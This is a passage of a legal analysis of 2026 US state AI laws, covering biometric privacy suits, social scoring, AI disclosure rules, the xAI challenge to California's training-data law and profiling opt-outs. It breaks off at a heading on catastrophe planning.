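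Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions accusing Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others of using their voices to train AI, Capitol News Illinois reports. A complaint against Nvidia alleges that it took voiceprints from public recordings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). Google and Meta have asked judges to dismiss the voice cases against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Texas's training exemption would probably defeat such claims there if the models only generate speech.

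Meta also wants an Illinois judge to dismiss a case over facial data. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photos, and that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA exempts certain financial institutions and their affiliates. If the court accepts Meta's reading, a large technology company could avoid the act by owning a payments business.

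Another lawsuit would be harder to defend against under Texas law. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a claim that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for a face recognition system. The training exemption does not apply if the smart glasses identify the people a wearer sees.

Californians have fewer ways to sue. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a resident's voiceprint case against Meta, finding that he had agreed to its use of his data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Accepting general terms would be a much weaker defense under BIPA, which requires written notice specifically about biometric data.

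### A face scraper and a city housing list

Suppose a company downloads 50 million pictures of people from public websites to train an image generator. If the software learns only from pixels, the company may never make a record of face geometry, and neither the Texas nor the Illinois biometric law would apply. But developers often use a program that locates the eyes, nose and mouth to crop and align faces. If the company does this, it may have captured face geometry without consent.

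In Texas, the training exemption probably protects a company that trains an image generator, as long as the exemption covers capturing biometric data, because the generator does not identify people. It can draw a celebrity on request, but it does not work out who an unknown person is. In Illinois, the company could face an expensive class action if its face measurements can identify people, because it has no written releases. California's act covers biometric information only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to establish identity, so the generator probably falls outside those rules.

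The same company then uses the pictures to build a face search tool and sells it to Texas police. The training exemption no longer applies because the tool identifies people, but the security exemption covers investigating a person responsible for illegal activity. So the company still needs no consent when police use the tool to find suspects. Without the security exemption, it could generally disclose biometric identifiers to police only in response to a warrant.

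Other uses are riskier for the company. Identifying peaceful protesters or a lost hiker has no obvious connection to crime, and selling the tool to a dating service is an ordinary commercial use. Frost Brown Todd warns that collecting social media photos for face recognition may require consent, and this warning applies to customers like the dating service.

The police department must also comply with section 552.054. The tool uses images gathered from the internet, and the section can apply even if the police did not gather them. But the department violates it only if the gathering infringes someone's rights. The most obvious such right is the right to consent under section 503.001. TRAIGA's security exemption, which benefits security companies, removes that right for police investigations and so weakens the act's limit on government.

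BIPA does not apply to government contractors "when working for" a public body in Illinois. This exemption would probably not cover pictures a company scanned before it had a police contract. In 2022, the face search company Clearview AI settled a BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to Illinois police.

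Suppose a Texas city has 100 housing vouchers for 400 eligible families. An AI system gives each family a "reliability" score based on missed job-training sessions, overdue library books and complaints at a recreation center. Families with low scores go to the bottom of the list.

The city has probably violated section 552.053. The ban covers ratings similar to a social score, so calling the number a reliability score does not avoid it. Library books also have nothing to do with housing. The city could argue that job training and housing are related because both belong to the same welfare system, but losing a home over two missed sessions would still look disproportionate. A score violates the section if it may lead to such treatment, even if an official makes the final decision.

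The city could lawfully use AI to rank families by income, disability or homelessness, because these are good reasons to give someone housing help first. Penalizing families for unpaid rent in the city's own apartments is a closer case. The debt is clearly related to housing, but the penalty would have to be proportionate to it. The ban would not cover a fixed points table, because that is not AI. It also would not cover a private landlord that used the city's original software to choose tenants, though fair housing law would still apply.

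## Telling people that AI is in use

Disclosure is the lightest regulation in these laws, because a company or agency may keep using AI as long as it tells someone. The laws differ in what people must be told and who must tell them.

| What people learn | Law | Who must tell them |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to AI | Section 552.051 of TRAIGA | Texas government agencies; health care providers |
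| AI shaped a decision or document | HB 3773; California's SB 524 | Illinois employers; California police |
| Content is synthetic | Nevada's AB 73; California's SB 942 | Political advertisers; makers of popular AI generators |
| What a model learned from | California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI |

### Talking to AI in Texas

Texas's Section 552.051 requires a governmental agency that offers an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" to tell each consumer, before or during the interaction, that they are interacting with AI. The agency must do this even if the fact would be obvious to a reasonable person. California's SB 243 requires the equivalent disclosure for companion chatbots only if a reasonable person could be misled. The Texas rule leads to some unnecessary disclosures but leaves less room for dispute about when disclosure is required.

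Texas requires the disclosure to be clear and conspicuous, written in plain language, and free of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. Agencies may provide the disclosure through a hyperlink to a separate page. Few people click such links, so this option is hard to reconcile with the "conspicuous" requirement unless the link is prominent and gives the message itself, as in "You are chatting with AI". A link labeled "Terms" at the foot of the page would probably not be enough.

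Under TRAIGA's definition of a consumer, an agency does not have to notify a visitor from Oklahoma or a builder asking about public contracts, though the agency will probably label its chatbot for everyone. More importantly, the rule for agencies covers only interactions with AI. If an agency uses AI to score applications for benefits and a clerk mails the results, section 552.051 does not require the agency to tell applicants about the AI.

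The section also doesn't require most private companies to disclose their use of AI. An airline can let customers think its chatbot is human, although a deception that affects a purchase could violate Texas's general consumer protection law.

Health care providers are the exception. If they use AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", they must give the disclosure to the patient or the patient's representative by the date they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

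The drafting is awkward because the required message is that the person is *interacting* with AI, and a patient whose X-ray goes through image-reading software never interacts with it. Providers probably owe notice even then, since "in relation to" is a much broader phrase than the one the legislature used for agencies. A doctor whose software drafts visit notes should therefore disclose it, though a provider could argue that it owes notice only for chatbots and similar tools. A line in the intake forms would probably be enough, because the section does not require providers to name the tool or repeat the notice.

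Another Texas law, SB 1188, has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis and to review the AI's records. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health. Neither is necessary if a licensed provider reviews the message first, an exception that Texas does not have.

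### Whether unfunded agencies must comply

Section 9 of TRAIGA may let state agencies avoid the notice. It excuses an agency from a required action unless the legislature has "specifically appropriated" money for that action in that fiscal year.

Read literally, the funding condition covers the chatbot notice, because "shall disclose" is mandatory and posting a notice is an action. Legislatures rarely set aside money for posting a short notice, so most state agencies could ignore the rule.

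The literal reading is probably correct, even though it makes little sense for a duty that costs so little. Section 9 applies "notwithstanding any other section of this Act", which strongly suggests that the excuse prevails over the notice rule. The best counterargument is that an agency can avoid the duty by switching off its chatbot, which would make the notice a condition of using AI and not a task that needs a budget. TRAIGA also supports this view by listing "reasonable notice" about state agencies' use of AI among its purposes.

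Section 9 should have little practical effect. It refers only to a "state agency", so cities, counties and private clinics must still give notice. An agency may use other available funds to comply. If it does not comply, it must certify this to the state's Legislative Budget Board and estimate the cost, which would be embarrassing when the notice could be a single sentence on a web page. Section 9 also excuses only duties to act, so state agencies must obey the ban on social scoring even without funding.

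### Police reports in California

Some police departments use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. California's SB 524 requires departments in the state to have a policy that makes these reports disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must also sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are correct.

The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the program and which recordings the program drew on. If a report describes a driver reaching under the seat, a defense lawyer could use the draft and the footage to check whether the camera captured this, the software made it up, or the officer added it later. A notice that AI was used would give the lawyer a reason to ask about the report, but no draft to compare it with.

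Section 552.051 would not require even a notice for a Texas police report drafted with AI, because the drafting tool does not interact with consumers. California's constitution generally requires the state to reimburse local governments for the cost of new duties, while Texas's section 9 excuses the duty itself.

### Notice to workers in Illinois

Illinois's HB 3773 requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in hiring and other decisions the law lists. The General Assembly did not specify what the notice must contain, when it is due or how employers must deliver it, but it ordered the Illinois Department of Human Rights to adopt the necessary rules.

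The Illinois Department of Human Rights' draft rules of May 15, 2026 required notice whether or not a tool had a discriminatory purpose or effect. An employer might claim that a fair tool needs no notice, because the duty refers to "the purposes described in paragraph (1)", the paragraph that bans discriminatory AI. This misreading would make the duty nearly useless, since no employer would announce that its software discriminates.

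The draft required notice whenever AI output "influences or facilitates" a listed decision, even if a person made the final choice. Uses "merely incidental" to the decision were exempt, as was using AI to design a job posting. The notice had to include:

- the system's developer and, where applicable, its product name and vendor;
- the decisions it would influence and the types of jobs involved;
- its purpose and the categories of personal data it would collect or process;
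- a contact for questions;
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation, and how to do so.

The draft did not require employers to reveal trade secrets. Applicants would have received the notice in the job posting. Current employees and their unions would have received it every year, and within 30 days after the employer adopted a new or substantially updated system. The 30-day deadline conflicted with another sentence, which barred an employer from using AI in a covered decision unless it gave notice. It was unclear whether an employer could use a new system to score a worker for discipline on the fifth day if it did not give notice until the thirtieth.

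Employers would have had to put the notice in their handbooks, on their premises where they usually post notices, and on any website where they usually post them, with a prominent link from the homepage. The notice would have had to be in the languages their workers commonly spoke and accessible to people with disabilities. Employers would also have had to keep copies of notices and records of AI use for three years.

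These rules never became final. The department announced their withdrawal on June 2, citing a need to work with other state agencies, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026). The department also canceled the public hearing planned for June 10. Seyfarth describes the withdrawal as temporary but notes that it leaves the requirements for a valid notice unclear.

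Suppose a Chicago hotel uses AI to rank applicants and assign shifts. A handbook sentence such as "we use AI in hiring and scheduling" arguably satisfies the statute for current staff. Applicants usually cannot read the handbook, so the hotel should also put a notice in its job postings. Following the withdrawn draft would be safest, though the statute probably does not require all its details. The hotel has reason to be careful because the AI provision gives no time to correct a missing notice, although the same act lets the department give employers 30 days to fix a missing poster about workers' rights.

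Illinois's HB 3773 requires employers to tell people that AI is in use, but not to explain how the tool judged a particular person or to let anyone refuse it. The state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, goes further for employers that use AI to analyze applicants' recorded interviews. They must explain beforehand how the AI works and get the applicant's consent. California's coming rules on automated decisions will also require advance notice and a right to opt out.

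### Altered images in Nevada's elections

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 73* (2025) requires political communications with synthetic media to carry the statement "This (image/video/audio) has been manipulated". A video must show it throughout. An audio recording must include it at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in between if the recording is longer than two minutes. A still image needs only a "clear and conspicuous" label.

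Synthetic media means a realistic but false image or recording, made with AI, that seems to show a real person in a way that did not occur. It must also create a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the unaltered original. Improving the lighting in a candidate's portrait would not qualify. This comparison is harder to apply to a video generated entirely by AI, because no original exists. A court would probably compare such a video with the person's actual conduct, since the law would otherwise not cover the most convincing fakes.

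The Nevada Independent's *With political AI images on the rise, Nevada hopes new disclosure rule* describes an ad by congressional candidate Lydia Dominguez that dressed her opponent, Representative Susie Lee, as a mobster. The article concludes that the law would require a label, which is likely but not certain. The image shows a real person in a scene that never happened, but few viewers would think Lee wore the costume, so it may not change their understanding of her. The law exempts satire and parody only "as part of entertainment", and a campaign ad probably does not count as entertainment.

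The law also covers flattering images. Reno council member Devon Reese, for example, had published a video with his face on a professional surfer's body. A similar video would now need a label if it looked realistic enough, even though nobody is attacked in it.

At least one political group has complied with the disclosure requirement. The Nevadan's *Nevada attempts to address deepfakes ahead of 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the Washoe County Republican Party posted an AI image of Aaron Ford, Nevada's attorney general and a Democratic candidate for governor, in front of closed oil refineries, with the disclosure in the bottom right corner.

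Reports conflict on the penalty for leaving out the label. The Nevadan gives it as $10,000, while The Nevada Independent reports that the law imposes no financial penalty. AB 73 contains no fine. The $10,000 figure may come from Nevada's general campaign penalties, which the act does not mention. The act does let candidates ask a court for an injunction if an unlabeled communication depicts them. Riley Sutton, a Democratic strategist, told The Nevada Independent that the law has "very little teeth" because campaigns can post through anonymous accounts. His objection is strongest in the last days of a campaign, when a court may be unable to identify the poster and stop the ad before people vote.

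### Marks from the generator

California's SB 942 makes the company that produces an AI generator, rather than the person who uses it, responsible for disclosure. It applies to generators that have more than one million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. The company must embed hidden data in the images, video and audio its system produces, identifying the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The company must also give users the option of a visible label and offer a free tool that detects the hidden data.

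This is more reliable than Nevada's approach in one respect, because a picture can carry a mark without a dishonest campaign's cooperation. But voters will not notice a hidden mark. To find it, they would have to suspect the picture, guess which company's system made it, and upload it to that company's tool. Until 2027, when large online platforms must start showing such information to users, the law mainly helps journalists and others who are already checking.

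Because SB 942 was delayed to August 2026, makers of AI generators had no duty under it during the first seven months of the election year. The law excludes text, which is much harder to mark because anyone can retype or reword it. The lack of a mark does not prove that a picture is real, since the picture could come from a small company's generator or from software that someone modified to remove the mark.

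### Summaries of training data

AB 2013 covers how a model was made, not any particular conversation or image. A developer must post a summary before making a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and to later versions with substantial changes. It exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense.

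The summary must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and describe the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points. It must also disclose whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

The law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer does not have to list every book or website. A novelist could learn that a model's training data included copyrighted books, but probably not whether it included her own novel. The summary is more useful to a business choosing a model, because the business might avoid a supplier that used unlicensed data. The legislature did not define "high-level summary", and the usefulness of the information depends on what that term means.

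### AI that claims to be a nurse

Oregon and California also prohibit giving the false impression that a chatbot is a licensed professional. The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to the use of nursing titles* (2025) bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using certain titles. According to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50 (2025), these include Certified Nursing Assistant and Certified Registered Nurse Anesthetist.

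Oregon's original bill covered the title "nurse" and similar titles. Legislative records show a discussion of how the bill applied to particular license types, after which an amendment replaced this wording with a list of specific titles and abbreviations. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Nurse Amy" might therefore fall outside the ban, even though most patients would find that name at least as convincing as an abbreviation.

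Oregon's rule is also unclear about who violates it. The ban applies to the nonhuman entity, but nobody can sue or fine software. A corporation is literally a nonhuman entity too, and the state could argue that a company uses a title when its chatbot does. This is the most practical reading, though a company might object that the legislature should have named developers and deployers if it meant them.

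California's AB 489 solves both problems. It prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from using words or phrases that falsely imply a health care license, whether in advertising or in the system's output. It also prohibits implying that a licensed person is providing the AI's advice. The name "Nurse Amy" would probably violate the law, as would a chatbot's claim to be a psychiatrist, a profession that Oregon's law does not cover. California's health licensing boards have jurisdiction over violations.

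### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Opponents of disclosure laws argue that the state should not dictate what a company says, and that a required label can make lawful technology look dangerous. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel particular speech, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is difficult to do.

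States can more easily defend requirements that businesses disclose facts about their own products or services. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee" arrangements to disclose that clients might still owe court costs. Under that decision, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

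The Court set limits on required disclosures in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post notices about state-funded abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notices concerned the state's services and abortion was a controversial topic. California had also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license, in as many as 13 languages. The Court found this requirement too burdensome, and the state had not shown that the harm it addressed was real.

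Some of the 2026 laws raise few First Amendment problems under these cases. Government bodies have no First Amendment rights against the state that created them, so Texas can require notices from its agencies and California can require them from its police. The Texas notice for patients also raises few problems because it is short, factual and about the provider's own service. TRAIGA's free speech clause should not excuse a clinic from a disclosure that the Constitution allows.

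Illinois's basic notice should also survive a First Amendment challenge, since an employer only has to disclose its own use of AI. The withdrawn rules would have been more vulnerable because they required notice in several locations and languages, which an employer could have compared to the burdens in *NIFLA*. Illinois would have had a good justification for the language requirement, though, since some workers do not read English.

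AB 489 forbids false claims but does not require anyone to make a particular statement, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Oregon's ban is harder to defend in some cases because, as written, it could cover a character who is a registered nurse in an AI-generated story, which deceives nobody. A court would probably read the ban as covering only real claims of professional status.

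Nevada's label requirement faces a more serious challenge because campaign speech is not commercial, so the state cannot rely on *Zauderer*. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring political ads to disclose who paid for them. But a label about manipulation makes speakers cast doubt on their own message, which is more intrusive than naming a sponsor. AB 73 also covers any "person" and sets no spending minimum, so it could apply to a voter who posts one realistic picture.

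In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, a California law against deceptive election content, but left in place a rule on spoken labels for audio. He struck down the law in August 2025. It had required labels on parody videos to use text as large as the largest other text in the video, which could have filled the whole screen. Nevada's law has a better chance in court because it sets no minimum text size and does not ban a manipulated ad that carries the label, but its narrow exemption for satire is a weakness.

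### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop AB 2013. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret. It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to *xAI v. Bonta* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

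The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. xAI's argument is stronger for data it collected before California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, when it could not have known that the state would require disclosure. But xAI still needs to show that a high-level summary would reveal something competitors could use. Stating that a model learned from public websites and licensed books would reveal very little, and the law does not clearly require a precise list of sources, which might reveal a great deal.

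Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) dates the ruling to March 4, while Bloomberg Law and the law firm Jones Walker date it to March 5.

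The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that AB 2013 is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. xAI could still win with better evidence, for example by identifying a specific dataset whose disclosure would help a rival. AB 2013 stays in force while the case continues.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on July 22 in support of transparency. It argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute wants courts to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Its brief asks the court to uphold the denial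 of the injunction on the First Amendment claim, the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* explains.

Ninth Circuit precedent gives xAI some support. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It treated the reports as noncommercial speech about controversial subjects and applied strict scrutiny.

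AB 2013 seems different because the number of data points in a dataset is a fact about a product, not an opinion about what counts as hate speech. The copyright item is the closest to controversial, since developers are fighting lawsuits over whether they may train on copyrighted work. But a developer can disclose that its data include such work without admitting that it broke the law. California has the better argument on the First Amendment claim.

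The appeals court could rule narrowly, agreeing that xAI's evidence was too general and leaving the constitutional questions for later. A broader published ruling would also bind federal trial courts in Nevada and Oregon, but not those in Texas or Illinois.

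## The right to refuse automated profiling

The consumer privacy acts of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island do not mention artificial intelligence, but they affect it, mainly through the right to opt out of profiling. A resident who opts out does not have to show that the software is biased or that anyone intended harm. But all three acts exempt most of the organizations that make important decisions about people, including banks. California's rules on automated decisions cover more people, including workers, but businesses do not have to comply with the main requirements until January 1, 2027.

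### Who must comply, and what counts as profiling

The table compares Indiana's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 5* (2023), Kentucky's *An Act relating to consumer data privacy and making an appropriation therefor* and the *Rhode Island Data Transparency and Privacy Protection Act* (2024). A company must comply if it meets either threshold.

| | Indiana | Kentucky | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Data on 100,000 residents | Data on 100,000 residents | Data on 35,000 residents, not counting data used only for payments |
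| Threshold for data sellers | 25,000 residents and over 50% of revenue from selling data | Same as Indiana | 10,000 residents and over 20% of revenue from selling data |
| Profiling means | "solely automated processing" | "automated processing" | "automated processing" |
| Residents can opt out of profiling that furthers | Significant decisions | Significant decisions | "solely automated" significant decisions |

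Rhode Island's main threshold is the lowest, but the state has only about 1.1 million people, so a company needs data on about 3% of residents to reach it, compared with about 1.5% in Indiana. A landlord with a few hundred apartments is unlikely to meet any of these thresholds.

In all three states, profiling evaluates or predicts things such as a person's economic situation, health, reliability or behavior. A fixed formula for scoring rental applicants counts as profiling, although it would probably not count as AI under TRAIGA.

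The right to opt out covers profiling "in furtherance of" decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". These are decisions to provide or deny lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care or basic necessities. A score can further a decision even if it is one of several factors.

### What "solely automated" means

In Kentucky, a consumer's right to opt out of profiling does not depend on whether an employee approves each of the scores a company's model gives to applications, because neither the definition of profiling nor the opt-out right includes the word "solely".

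Indiana's definition of profiling includes the word "solely," but the word describes the processing, not the decision. If a model calculates a score without human help, a resident can probably still opt out even though an employee approves the decision later. The law firm Wyrick Robbins' *Privacy at the Crossroads of America* nevertheless calls the state's right "markedly more limited" because of the word.

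The company could respond that Indiana defines processing as any "set of operations", manual or automated, and that the employee's review is one of those operations. This argument seems weaker because the act distinguishes profiling from the decision it furthers, and the review is part of the decision. The company would have a better case if employees contributed to the score itself, for example by rating each applicant's interview. The Indiana Attorney General's *Consumer Data Bill of Rights* omits "solely" from its definition of profiling. This suggests that the office may not apply that word strictly, though a guide cannot change the statute.

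Rhode Island's right covers only "solely automated decisions," a phrase the General Assembly did not define. A company could defeat the right by having an employee approve every decision and arguing that a person made them all. The best response is that someone who approves everything without looking is not deciding anything. European regulators interpret similar words in the EU's data protection law this way, so a token review does not count. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

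A Rhode Island court does not have to follow European law, but it should also reject token reviews, because otherwise a company could avoid the opt-out right by hiring one clerk. But if employees study the applications and sometimes overrule the model, residents probably cannot opt out, even if the model still determines most results.

### How the exemptions shrink the list

Each state lists lending first among significant decisions, but all three acts exempt financial institutions, their affiliates and data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. Under that law, financial institutions include insurers and online lenders as well as banks, so most insurance decisions are exempt too.

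Other exemptions remove most of the remaining decisions. The acts list employment opportunities among the covered decisions but exclude people acting in an employment context and data about job applicants. They also exempt government bodies, colleges and most health care providers. That leaves mainly housing and basic necessities. Even there, a landlord that uses a credit or tenant-screening report may be exempt to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates that use.

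The acts also allow a company to take steps that a person requests before entering into a contract. A landlord could claim that scoring a rental application is such a step. If courts accepted this argument broadly, the right would have little effect, since most of the listed decisions begin with an application. But the company must prove that it qualifies for the exception and that its processing is reasonably necessary and proportionate. A landlord whose staff could easily read the applications would struggle to prove that automated scoring is reasonably necessary.

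### Opting out in practice

According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act*, residents use their rights by following the instructions in each company's privacy notice. In all three states the company has 45 days to respond and can take another 45, which is too slow for someone who needs an apartment next month. Opting out is somewhat easier in Rhode Island, where residents can appoint an agent to do it and companies don't have to verify who sent the request.

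None of the acts requires a company to warn people before it profiles them. Indiana and Kentucky require companies to explain prominently how to opt out of data sales and targeted advertising, but not profiling, so the right to refuse profiling may appear only deep in a privacy policy. The acts also do not specify how a company must make decisions about someone who has opted out, or require it to reconsider earlier ones.

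Opting out may also cost money in Indiana. The attorney general's guide says companies cannot charge residents more for using their rights, but state law, which prevails over the guide, expressly allows a different price or selection of goods for people who opt out of profiling, data sales or targeted advertising. Kentucky has no such exception, and Rhode Island forbids charging more, apart from loyalty programs and similar offers. A Rhode Island company can, however, refuse to provide a service that requires data the customer won't let it collect.

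### The data protection assessment

Whether or not anyone opts out, companies must write an assessment of any profiling that creates a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial injury or other substantial harm. In Indiana and Kentucky, the assessment must weigh the benefits of the profiling against the risks that remain after safeguards. Rhode Island requires an assessment but does not specify this test. A state's attorney general can demand the assessment, but the public cannot see it.

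Rhode Island's duty to assess profiling is not limited to solely automated decisions. A company that has employees review its model's results may therefore be exempt from the opt-out but still has to assess the profiling.

The assessment duty covers processing that began in 2026, except in Kentucky, where it starts with processing from June 1, 2026. Kentucky's original text also required an assessment if profiling risked any disparate impact. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 473* (2025) limited this to unlawful disparate impact. The change is substantive, although the official summary calls it technical, because a company that considers a disparity legally justified can now argue that this part of the duty does not apply.

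### California's rules on automated decisions

The board of California's privacy agency approved the rules on July 24, 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have an extra year to meet the duties on automated decisions. The rules apply to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data.

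A business must comply if it uses automated technology for significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. It has four main duties:

- **Notice before use.** The business must explain why it uses the technology, how it works and how people can opt out.
- **Opt-out.** People can refuse to let the technology decide about them.
- **Access.** On request, the business must explain the technology's logic and how it used the output to reach a decision about that person.
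- **Risk assessment.** The business must weigh risks and benefits before it starts. For uses that began before 2026 and continue, it has until the end of 2027.

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse opt-outs for some hiring and work-assignment tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many Californians will therefore get an appeal instead of a right to refuse. An appeal is often more useful to someone already rejected by a model.

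The rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output "without human involvement". According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every result in seconds would not meet this test.

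This definition is much clearer than Rhode Island's undefined phrase, but as the National Law Review points out, a business with enough human involvement avoids the compliance duties altogether. Reviewers can have the required training and authority and still agree with the software nearly every time, because people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation.

An earlier draft would have prevented this by also covering technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. In February 2025 the business group CalChamber (2025) asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to limit the opt-out to decisions made without human involvement. The agency later changed the definition and attributed its revisions to public comments and "further consideration" (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

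California's privacy law protects employees, job applicants and contractors, but the Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island acts do not. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes this difference between California and Indiana. From January, a Californian whose employer uses software to choose whom to dismiss will have rights under California's rules.

### A loan application rejected in seconds

Suppose an online lender's model rejects a woman's application for a personal loan, and a clerk confirms the rejection in four seconds without opening her file. The table compares her rights with those of a rental applicant whom a large landlord rejects in the same way, using its own model and no credit report. In both examples, the company meets the size thresholds.

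| State | Loan applicant | Rental applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | None, because the lender is exempt | Can probably opt out |
| Kentucky | None, because the lender is exempt | Can opt out |
| Rhode Island | None, because the lender is exempt | Can opt out if the clerk's review is too slight to count |
| California | Probably none, because her data are exempt | From 2027, notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal |

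The clerk makes no difference to the loan applicant in Indiana, Kentucky or Rhode Island, because those states exempt the whole lender. California exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, not the lender. The Act covers people who apply for personal loans, even if the lender rejects them, so her application is probably exempt there too. California's rules list lending as a significant decision, but they probably won't apply to most consumer loans.

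The answer in California changes if she wants the loan for her bakery, because the federal law covers only financial services for personal, family or household use. California's privacy law also protects residents in business matters. From January 1, 2027, the lender would have to notify her before using the model and explain its decision on request. It would also have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, because a four-second confirmation does not count as human involvement. The other three acts would still give her no rights in this case.

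Federal law gives the loan applicant some protection in all four states. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for the rejection, and if the lender used a credit report, she can get a copy and dispute mistakes in it. Neither right lets her require a person to make the decision.

The right is of little use to the rental applicant in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island once she has been rejected. She could opt out and apply again, but the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else by then. The landlord could also claim the exception for steps taken before a contract.

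### Opt-outs compared with bans

An opt-out has two advantages over a ban. People can use it without proving anything, whereas the Texas attorney general has to prove intent under most of TRAIGA's bans. An opt-out also leaves the technology available to people who benefit from it. For example, a model may approve a tenant with an unusual work history whom a prejudiced manager would reject.

An opt-out protects only the people who use it. If a model wrongly rejects one group, a few members opting out will not correct it for the rest. A ban on discriminatory effects, such as the one in Illinois's HB 3773, also protects people who have never heard of the model.

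Few people are likely to opt out of profiling. They would have to learn about it before a company makes its decision, find the right instructions and repeat the request at every company, perhaps while worrying that opting out will hurt their application. Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island don't require companies to report how many people opt out, so reliable figures may never exist.

People use easy opt-outs. The federal Do Not Call Registry, which lets people refuse most telemarketing calls with one free registration, holds more than 250 million phone numbers. Profiling is harder to refuse in one step, because someone may want a model to assess one application but not another. For applications, states would probably help more people by requiring every rejection letter to disclose the profiling and offer an appeal to a person with the time and authority to change the result.

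## Duties to prepare for harm in advance

Texas's TRAIGA mostly punishes companies after their AI causes harm, rather than requiring them to look for dangers beforehand. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to plan for disasters, publish their plans and report serious incidents to the state. Early drafts of TRAIGA also required companies to prepare, but for the risk of biased decisions about jobs and loans rather than disasters.

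A few other laws impose smaller duties to prepare for harm. Companies in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island must assess risky profiling, and operators of companion chatbots in California must have a suicide-prevention protocol. But of the laws that took effect on January 1, 2026, only California's SB 53 requires developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk, report safety incidents to the state and protect employees who warn about the danger.

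Requiring companies to prepare for harm makes most sense when a penalty would come too late. A developer with revenue just above SB 53's $500 million threshold probably could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and no payment can undo deaths. But every covered company has to do the paperwork, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone.

### What counts as a catastrophe

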